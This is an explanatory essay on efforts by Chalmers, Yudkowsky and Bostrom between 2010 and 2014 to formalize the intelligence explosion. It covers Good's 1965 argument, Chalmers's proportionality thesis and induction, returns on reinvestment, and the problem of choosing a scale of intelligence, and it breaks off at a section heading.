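# Attempts to formalize the intelligence explosion, 2010 to 2014: Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on returns to reinvested intelligence

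## What claim did these writers want to make precise?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent successors, which do the same, until the result far exceeds human intelligence. Accounts of the process usually start with an artificial intelligence (AI) good enough at computer science to improve its own program or write a better one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades afterwards, it appeared mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, and few people tried to state it precisely enough for a critic to check line by line.

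Between 2010 and 2014, three writers tried to make the idea of an intelligence explosion precise, all starting from the same few sentences by I. J. Good. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, laid out the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recast it as a question about returns on investment. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the speed of the explosion as a ratio of effort to difficulty.

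### Good's argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, and most of it is a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. The intelligence explosion takes up a paragraph near the beginning and a couple of sentences at the end. Good had already described the same mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

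The argument starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument still needs a reason, between its last two steps, why a machine that designs better than we do should be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers starts with M1, a machine that people design, which therefore can't be better than the best machine people can design. M1 is a better designer than people are, so the best machine it can design, M2, is better than the best machine people can design, and therefore better than M1. The same reasoning then applies to M2 and each machine after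 it. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

If the more intelligent machine is always the better designer, this argument works, but it establishes only that each machine is more intelligent than the last, not by how much. Suppose M1 scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, M2 scores 110, M3 115 and M4 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, as the argument assumes, but none ever reaches 120. Improvements could therefore continue forever without adding up to anything people would call an explosion. The argument also doesn't establish how long each generation would take, which could be a week or a century. Good needed to show how much each improvement helps with the next, but at that point in the text he only asserts that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

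Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left behind also follows partly from his definition. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity has already left human intelligence behind, even without an intelligence explosion. The harder step is the earlier one, from a machine about as clever as a person to an ultraintelligent one, and here Good offers a guess. The scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed fairly probable that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. He gives no reason for this claim about how much extra intelligence extra spending buys, which is the kind of claim the later writers wanted to examine.

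Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. The missed date does little to weaken his argument, which is about what would follow once such a machine existed. He thought that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything again, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations just before this proviso. The premises, curves and ratios of 2010 to 2014 address whether there would be an explosion, which is a separate question from whether anyone could control it.

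### Returns and reinvestment

Yudkowsky took his vocabulary for the problem from economics. A return is what an investment yields beyond the amount put in. Someone who puts £100 into a business that pays 10 per cent a year receives £10 after the first year. If she spends each year's £10, after twenty years she has spent £200 and still has £100 in the business. If she reinvests each return, she earns 10 per cent on £110 in the second year and on £121 in the third, and after twenty years her stake is worth about £673. Her stake grows exponentially because it increases by the same percentage each year.

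It depends on the rate staying constant. Suppose the business runs out of good uses for her money, and the rate halves every year, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, then 1.25. She reinvests everything and gains something every year, but her stake never reaches £122. Suppose instead that bigger sums open up better opportunities, so the rate rises in proportion to the stake, from 10 per cent a year on £100 to 20 per cent on £200. With continuous compounding, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, and the formula makes her stake infinite at the end of the tenth year. No real business does this, and something the formula leaves out would stop the growth first. The investor behaved the same way in all these cases, and only the return on the money she reinvested differed.

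An AI, or a group of people and AIs, can reinvest thinking ability much as a business reinvests money. It uses mental work to improve the machinery of thought itself, through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The improved system can do more or better mental work, and some of that goes into the next round of improvement. The key quantity is how much further improvement each round produces, which Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If those returns shrink, like those of the business that runs out of opportunities, the process peters out, however clever the first machine was. Good in effect assumed that they do not, at least until the machines are far more intelligent than we are.

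The comparison with money is loose in two respects. First, a larger stake does not make a financial investor any shrewder, but when intelligence is invested in improving itself, each improvement changes how well the next investment goes. This is why the idea looks so explosive to the people who believe in it. Second, a 10 per cent return on money has a clear meaning because money has agreed units, and intelligence has none. Chalmers begins by assuming that some measure of intelligence exists and returns to the difficulty later in the article.

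### Smarter minds, faster minds and faster growth

People who talk about an intelligence explosion often mean something else, and many of them call it a "singularity", which adds to the confusion. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of that word, including accelerating technological change in general and a point past which nobody can predict the future. Two related ideas in particular need to be distinguished from Good's.

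In a speed explosion, minds run faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by hardware designers, and human-level AIs take over the designing. After two years their hardware is twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out infinitely many doublings, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

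Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent. Minds could keep getting better while running at a constant speed, with each generation taking as long to design its successor as the last one did, or they could keep getting faster without getting better. The two could also happen together. If each doubling of speed came with 10 per cent more intelligence, both quantities would pass every finite level within the same four years. In practice they may be harder to separate, since a fast enough designer can try many more designs and so may find a better one. Chalmers separates them by stipulating that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence.

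A general economic speed-up is also different from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's example is a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers can do the work of skilled people, for instance by running emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. Factories can produce these workers to meet demand, whereas human workers have to grow up first, and Hanson finds that the world economy would double within months. But the workers in the model are no smarter than existing humans, and the model does not address whether a smarter worker could invent something smarter still.

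The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. Figures on processor speeds bear on a speed explosion, and the long record of economic output bears on an economic one. Neither directly shows whether a more intelligent designer finds the next improvement easier or harder to make.

### What formal work existed by 2010

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might well go from obscurity to world-dominating power in weeks or at most a few years, because an AI can redesign the machinery it designs with. Hanson thought that most useful tools rest on thousands of small insights from a large community, so AI as a whole might advance very fast without any one project pulling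 far ahead. He cited Douglas Engelbart as a cautionary example. Engelbart's team set out in the 1960s to build tools for building better tools, and it produced the computer mouse but displaced hardly anything. Each man offered some growth mathematics, but neither was persuaded by the other's. On 10 December Hanson wrote that there was "just not much there" at the core of the argument, and the next day Yudkowsky posted a list of his positions, explicitly without justifications. They debated again in person in June 2011 and still disagreed, and they never arrived at a model that both accepted.

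Formal models of rapid growth were not in short supply, as Sandberg's survey shows (Yudkowsky cites it under the year 2010). Several of the models it covers behave like a single equation:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge or technology, X′ is the rate at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, like the stake that earns a steady 10 per cent. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date; the investor whose rate rose with her stake had a φ of 2. If φ is less than 1, knowledge keeps growing, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. Sandberg considers the survey's most solid finding to be that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He thinks the infinities mark where the models stop applying, as they do in Newton's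 theory of gravity, and do not discredit them.

Solomonoff's 1985 model, for example, describes a community of computer scientists, human and artificial, that grows as money buys more computing power. The larger the community, the sooner computing power per dollar doubles again. Sandberg works through a version in which the doubling time starts at four years. The equations then go to infinity between four and five years after machines reach roughly human ability. Cutting spending to a hundredth only delays this to a little over twenty-one years. But the quantity that goes to infinity is, in effect, the number of computer scientists, and the model has no variable for how well any of them thinks.

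Sandberg labels each model with the meanings of "singularity" that it fits, and none of them gets the label for an intelligence explosion. He ends by pointing out the "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur", which he says may be the most important and hardest problem in the field. Solving it seems to require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least bounding their abilities and rates of growth.

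Yudkowsky quotes that passage on the second page of his report and takes it as his starting point. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, issued the work as a technical report of about ninety pages. In it, Yudkowsky poses an open problem, reasons about it informally, and proposes a way for people with rival views to state them as curves that past evidence could rule out, but he does not present a finished model.

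Chalmers began his 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. Much of it concerns how to make an explosion go well and whether a person could survive a transfer to a computer. He promises no knockdown argument about the explosion itself. He numbers his premises so that opponents have to say which one they deny, and everyone can then examine what follows from denying it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) is more than three hundred pages long and largely about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Its equation for the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, occupies part of one chapter. Yudkowsky recommends a 2012 survey chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence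 and Import*, as a compact summary of the period.

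## What must be true for human-level AI to lead to superintelligence?

Good gave no reason why each improvement should help enough with the next. Chalmers rewrote the argument so that this gap has a definite place in it, and a critic can point to the step that fails. He uses three labels. AI, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument runs:

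1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls lines 1 to 3 the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, and he qualifies every line with "absent defeaters."

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so "before too long" also means within centuries, perhaps with an extra one added. He kept the periods long on purpose. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030, and the novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the further steps after AI might reasonably take years.

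Even these loose time limits matter. Almost any steady growth would eventually reach AI++, but the claim that AI++ will arrive within centuries needs an argument. In a 2012 symposium on the article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant. He argued that intelligence would reach AI++ eventually anyway, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best.

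A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that stops an explosion, the conclusion that there will be an explosion unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. A discovery that nothing can be much more intelligent than a person would refute a premise of the argument rather than count as a defeater.

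Shortages are harder to classify. If a machine knows how to build its successor but can't get the electricity, it may have a capacity it can't use, or it may lack the capacity altogether. Chalmers notes the ambiguity and thinks it matters little for his purposes. It matters more to a forecaster, because if the shortage counts as a defeater, the argument can be sound even if superintelligence never appears.

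### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers offers two arguments that there will be AI. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long well enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

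The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer program could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer, because if the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers could build machines that use it too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

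Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened the evolutionary argument in the symposium by pointing out a selection effect. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on very few planets, but anyone who wonders about it necessarily lives on one of them, so our own existence is poor evidence that evolving it is easy. According to Uziel Awret's *Introduction* to the symposium (2012), they still concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on a planet like Earth is not exceedingly improbable. Part of their case was that some abilities evolved more than once, and Chalmers mentions the octopus as an example. In his reply, he nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the equivalence premise.

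That choice makes the next step, from AI to AI+, harder to establish. Chalmers's argument for this step relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If AI comes from an extendible method, AI+ follows almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether AI will come from one. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Chalmers notes that better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, making an emulation more accurate only makes it more like the person whose brain it copies. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming look more promising, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, or run the learning for longer.

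Emulation, the route to AI that Chalmers trusts most, may therefore produce human-level AI but nothing more intelligent. He answers that emulation would soon lead to another, extendible method. Emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or work in large clusters, engineers could modify the emulations, and scientists could use them to find out how thinking works. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how research would go, whereas the rest of the step is close to being true by definition.

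A critic could also accept that AI is possible but deny that AI+ is. People might already be as intelligent as anything can be, or we might be at a local peak, where more intelligent minds are possible but hard to reach. Or our ability to create intelligence might stop at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible in advance, though he has no proof against them. He adds that drugs, genetic changes or implants might bypass this step by raising human intelligence directly, and he counts sufficiently intelligent people with implants as AI+. He expects such enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion, since any system with a biological core would probably hit limits of speed and brain architecture.

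### The induction from AI+ to AI++

The amplification premise is where Good's reasoning comes in, and Chalmers recasts it as a mathematical induction, which proves something about every member of a sequence by showing that it holds for the first member and that each member passes it on to the next. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is its creator, human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system counts as *significantly* more intelligent than another only if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is by definition one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Then:

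1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. After every AIₙ, absent defeaters, comes an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If the sequence never ends, it reaches AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Line 1 is true by definition, since AI₁ is only a name for the first AI+.

The argument depends mainly on line 2, which repeats the reasoning about M1 and M2 but adds a minimum size for each step. Suppose that a significantly more intelligent designer can always build something significantly more intelligent than anything the lesser designer can build. AI₅ is at least δ ahead of AI₄, which built it, so AI₅ can build something at least δ beyond AI₄'s best, and hence at least δ beyond itself. That system is AI₆, which will exist if no defeater intervenes.

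Apart from the supposition about better designers, all of this is definition and simple logic. Chalmers calls the supposition the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his 2012 reply, he says more exactly that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He considers the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, and says that arguing against it is perhaps an opponent's most promising line. David Thorstad later took that line in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

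Line 3 could also fail if no number of steps of size δ could cover the distance from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers avoids this by making δ a ratio, such as 1.1, and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundredfold. Repeated multiplication by the same ratio eventually passes any multiple. But if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Chalmers considers only measures that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent, and he also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on any single measure.

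The proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers suggests a limit of 100. People must be able to build an AI of this type, and each one must be able to build a better one of the same type. The process could also start below the human level, with a much less intelligent program that could improve itself significantly and then do so again, though Chalmers doubts that such programs exist outside theory.

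### What the proportionality thesis is worth in numbers

If human intelligence is set at 100 and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the sequence runs 110, 121, 133.1 and so on, and the nth system scores 100 × 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold increase requires 1.1ⁿ to reach 100. Since log 100 / log 1.1 is about 48.3, the first system to reach it is AI₄₉. At 5 per cent a generation it takes 95 generations, and at 1 per cent it takes 463. If the thesis holds for only the 100 generations that Chalmers suggests, each gain has to be at least 4.7 per cent.

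In Chalmers's example of failure, the percentage gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. The scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, 120.6, and never pass 121.4, a total gain of about 21 per cent. Both sequences start with the same 10 per cent gain, so it is impossible to tell them apart from the first generation alone.

The decline doesn't have to be that steep to matter. Suppose the percentage gains fall more gently, to a half, a third and a quarter of the original 10 per cent, and so on. Intelligence then has no ceiling, but it takes roughly 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the human level. An opponent of the argument therefore only needs to show that the gains shrink fairly steadily, not that intelligence has an upper limit.

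The induction also doesn't refer to time. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, 98 years if each lasts two years and 490 years if each lasts ten, and the logic is equally good in all three cases. To fit them into thirty years, which is one reading of "within decades", a generation would have to last a little over seven months on average. Chalmers adds a premise to justify "soon after": AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains, so later steps are likely to go much faster than the step from humans to AI+. That is a reasonable guess about the thinking involved in design work, but it doesn't settle how long a whole generation takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as neglected and pivotal.

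### Structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three kinds. A structural obstacle would exist if no capacity amplifies itself in the way his induction requires. A correlation obstacle would exist if a capacity amplifies itself but none of the abilities people care about increase with it. A manifestation obstacle would exist if systems have the capacity but never use it, and Chalmers calls anything that prevents its use a defeater. He has no conclusive argument against any of the three.

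One structural obstacle would be an upper limit on intelligence close to the human level. Chalmers grants that physics and the theory of computation may set limits, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached them. Another obstacle would be that humans are not at a takeoff point: better minds are possible, but we can't build one. His reply relies on his earlier arguments for AI and AI+, so it is only as strong as those arguments.

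Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His main reply compares Alan Turing with an average human. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. He concludes that, if anything, a 10 per cent gain in ability should lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

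Chalmers's comparison involving Turing is suggestive, but the proportionality thesis is about how intelligent a designer's creations are. Turing's machines were not more intelligent than he was, and they did not design successors. The comparison also covers only one point on the scale of intelligence, so diminishing returns could set in ten generations later even if Chalmers is right about Turing.

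Chalmers has a better answer to the related worry that small improvements might lead only to a local peak. The space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of paths through it. A designer who sees a promising region some distance away can also jump there, which he calls "hill-leaping". These points make it less likely that a search would get stuck, but they don't establish how much each discovery would contribute to the next.

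Chalmers's fallback is that even with diminishing returns, a limited rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. In the 2012 reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He writes that even if the gap between this being and us were smaller than the gap between us and mice, it would at least match the gap between us and dogs. This may well be true, but it fits poorly with his stipulation that speed alone does not count as intelligence. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, one of the commentators, tried to separate speed explosions from intelligence explosions in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), and Chalmers conceded to him that the boundary is not easy to draw.

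Correlation obstacles arise because the ability that amplifies itself may be narrow. Programs that write ever better programs might be no better at science, diplomacy or war. Chalmers considers this an open question, but his partial answer is that designers could lack an ability themselves and still produce it, as long as skill at design goes together with skill at building systems that have it. For instance, he doubts that great designers would be especially happy, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they could create happy systems.

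Chalmers divides manifestation obstacles into circumstances and motives. Circumstances include disasters and resource shortages. Most feedback loops in nature end when they run out of something such as energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably also find new ones. He considers motives a more serious obstacle. People may lose the wish to build AI+, or governments may prevent it by law, money or force. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The machines may also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they conclude that a successor is not in their interests. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create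 greater AI+ might be enough to start the sequence, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems could otherwise restrain it.

Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three groups and thinks motives are the most likely to defeat an explosion. His argument makes an exception for this possibility, so someone could accept every premise and still think an explosion improbable because people or machines will choose not to have one. Chalmers says only that it is far from obvious that there will be defeaters.

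### The symposium of 2012

The symposium included 26 commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers and others. By Chalmers's count, about four thought an explosion likely, about eleven were sympathetic to the idea, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. He had numbered his premises so that sceptics would have to choose one to reject, and he said this had partially succeeded. Only three of the thorough sceptics engaged with the arguments in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky.

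The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a mild sceptic, drew on Bostrom's argument that simulated minds may come to outnumber all others, so that we are probably simulated. Prinz reasoned that if an explosion is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. He thought they would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. He added that we may well destroy ourselves first in more ordinary ways, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably leave most of their simulations to run unobserved, millions at a time, to gather statistics, and that such simulations would pose little danger to them. On the ordinary disasters, he claimed only that there will be an explosion absent defeaters. Prinz's objection disputes none of Chalmers's premises, and Chalmers's conclusion would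 still be true if Prinz were right and AI++ never arrived.

Bringsjord claimed that a premise must be false. The theory of computation classifies machines by which problems they can solve at all, and he argued that a machine in the class of ordinary computers can never create one in a higher class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. But this follows only if AI++ must be in the higher class, and Chalmers sees no reason why it should be. If human brains are in the ordinary class, then so are the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the limit of intelligence possible within it. Chalmers's answer seems decisive, since he defines AI++ by the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person, and a gap of that kind can exist within one class.

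McDermott came closest to identifying the argument's weak point. He called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions rule out such a series, since every AIₙ₊₁ must exceed its creator by at least δ. The reply is correct, but McDermott could have directed his objection at line 2 of the induction instead. If real improvements shrink as he described, at some point no system qualifies as the next AIₙ₊₁, and line 2 is false. Chalmers accepts that line 2 can be questioned but says McDermott's formal point gives no reason to question it.

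McDermott's other objection was that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that getting from AI to AI+ takes only a little extendibility, and that the step to AI++ doesn't depend on extendibility because more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. McDermott had stated his objection mathematically, asking for programs that could quickly solve ever larger problems of a notoriously hard kind. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in their 2012 chapter that an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people.

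Chalmers admitted to "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might largely determine whether his arguments succeed. This seems a fair description of their focus, but some commentators did raise the matter. Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander suggested that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly contradicts the thesis. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers instead addresses the claims that human-level AI is far off and that designing anything more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers himself observes that McDermott's shrinking series is also a case of diminishing returns.

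At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience objected that Good's argument might apply equally well to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would believe this, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers finds two likely faults in it. We may not be able to produce a superteacher at all, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, particularly as they approach the limits of the human brain. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI designers are free to change the machinery, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their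 pupils already have. This difference removes one cause of diminishing returns, but it is still unclear whether other causes would take its place.

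## Can the argument do without a single measure of intelligence?

Chalmers's induction requires each machine to be more intelligent than its designer by a fixed ratio. Ratios depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, so he concedes that rescaling can make the argument fail. Suppose people score 100 on a test and every machine scores twice as high as its designer. The table gives each score and its base-10 logarithm.

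| Generation | Score | Gain over designer | Logarithm of score | Gain over designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | – | 2.00 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 2.30 | 15% |
| 2 | 400 | 100% | 2.60 | 13% |
| 3 | 800 | 100% | 2.90 | 12% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100% | 3.20 | 10% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 100% | 3.51 | 9% |

Both halves of the table describe the same machines. Their scores grow exponentially and exceed a hundred times the human score by the seventh generation. The logarithms of the scores grow linearly, by 0.30 a generation, so their percentage gains shrink, as a believer in diminishing returns would expect. The logarithm would take 658 generations to grow a hundredfold, far more than the 100 generations that Chalmers suggests as a limit.

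Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence, but this doesn't determine which of the two scales to use, because both put the machines in the same order. We could choose between them only if we had firm judgements about how many times more intelligent one system is than another. Most people would say that a person is far more intelligent than a mouse, but few could say whether the factor is ten or a million.

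The problem also affects real measurements. In chess, a fixed gap in rating points corresponds to fixed odds of winning. If programs gain the same number of points every year, their progress is linear in points but exponential in the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds it unclear which description is better, and notes that returns can increase on one scale while they diminish on another. Progress in Anthropic's Claude models can also be described in two ways. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* counts doublings in the length of task that a model can complete, while a comment on it quotes the company's own trend, a straight line that rises about 13.6 points a year on a capability index. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that exponential growth in effective computing power may bring anything from linear to exponential growth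 in capabilities. That range comes partly from ignorance about the machines and partly from the lack of an agreed scale.

A common scale for all models would not remove the difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one that allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests, but a stretched version of it would still rank the models identically. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) fixes a canonical scale by definition. Its statements about growth still hold if the unit or zero point changes, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but they may not hold if the scale is replaced by its logarithm. Choosing a scale by convention makes the theorems definite, but a large number on that scale need not mean a large difference in the world.

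Whether measured intelligence goes to infinity can depend on the choice of scale. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose intelligence I is 1 if it plays perfectly. Suppose the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. As t approaches 1, the best program approaches perfect play without an intelligence explosion. On the scale 1/(1 − I), however, the best program scores 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because the best program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than the one at t.

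### G, G′ and H

Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". Many psychologists believe in a general intelligence, g, because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Critics doubt that g is a single thing, and even if it is, abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. Chalmers therefore works with specific capacities that one can compare between systems. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and H is a capacity that we care about. G′ (read "G prime") is the ability to create systems with G, so G′(x) is the highest level of G that a system x can give to anything it creates.

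He then defines two ways in which one capacity can go along with another. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) > G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

In words, a system with 10 per cent more G than another has at least 10 per cent more H. G *loosely tracks* H if for every level y there is some level x such that

if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y

In words, enough G guarantees any level of H one cares to name, however much G that takes. These relations only have to hold "downstream" from us, among systems that we create, that those systems create, and so on, with G rising at each step. The argument has two premises:

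1. G is self-amplifying relative to us. That is, G′(us) > G(us), and G strictly tracks G′ downstream from us.
2. G loosely tracks H downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

In the proof, AI₀ is us. By premise 1 we can create a system, AI₁, with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Since AI₁ has δ times our G, by strict tracking it has at least δ times our G′. Our G′ is at least G(AI₁), because we created AI₁. So G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G(AI₁), which means that AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same steps apply to AI₂ and to every system after it. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level, so G eventually passes any limit, and by loose tracking H does too.

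Let G be programming ability and H scientific ability, with both set at 100 for people. If the best program that people can write has a programming ability of 120, δ is 1.2. Strict tracking then requires that this program can write one with at least 144, which can write one with at least 172.8, and so on. Programming ability passes a hundred times the human level by the 26th generation.

Scientific ability may lag far behind programming ability. Suppose it rises by only ten points each time programming ability doubles. Loose tracking still holds, since enough doublings will carry scientific ability past any level. But at the 26th generation it is only 168, and it takes 39 generations to double and 3,764 to increase a hundredfold. Scientific ability rises faster in Chalmers's own illustration, where a thousandfold increase in G brings a hundredfold increase in H. At this δ, that takes 38 generations.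 Scientific ability might also level off at 150, however good the programs become. In that case premise 2 is false, and the explosion in programming ability does not extend to science.

Chalmers allows weaker premises, as he did with the original induction. One new possibility is that the two capacities amplify each other, with better science leading to better programming and vice versa.

### What the proof leaves open

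The proof is valid, but it shows only that if some capacity amplifies itself in this sense and also raises another that we care about, both will explode unless something prevents it. Strict tracking between G and G′ restates the proportionality thesis for one capacity, and it is an empirical claim. For programming, Chalmers says it is "not unreasonable" to hold that better programmers could create better programmers. That is weaker than what premise 1 requires, because the percentage gains could still shrink from one program to the next.

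The problem of scale also returns, because strict tracking compares ratios. In the table above, every machine designs one with twice its own score, so strict tracking holds exactly for the scores. It fails for their logarithms, because the first machine then has 15 per cent more G than people but only 13 per cent more G′.

Even so, restating the argument makes the problem less damaging. The first half of the proof works on any scale on which G strictly tracks G′, even an artificial one like 1/(1 − I). Premise 2 prevents this from being a trick, provided that H is measured in units that matter for their own sake, such as the number of diseases cured. If the machines' real improvement is tapering off, H will level off in those units, and relabelling G cannot make G loosely track H. The argument can therefore do without a single measure of intelligence, but someone has to name a suitable H and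 show that G raises it far enough, in few enough generations.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about. This is a good defence of a human-centred H but a weaker defence of G, which has to capture how well machines build other machines, whatever people value.

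### Definitions of intelligence then in use

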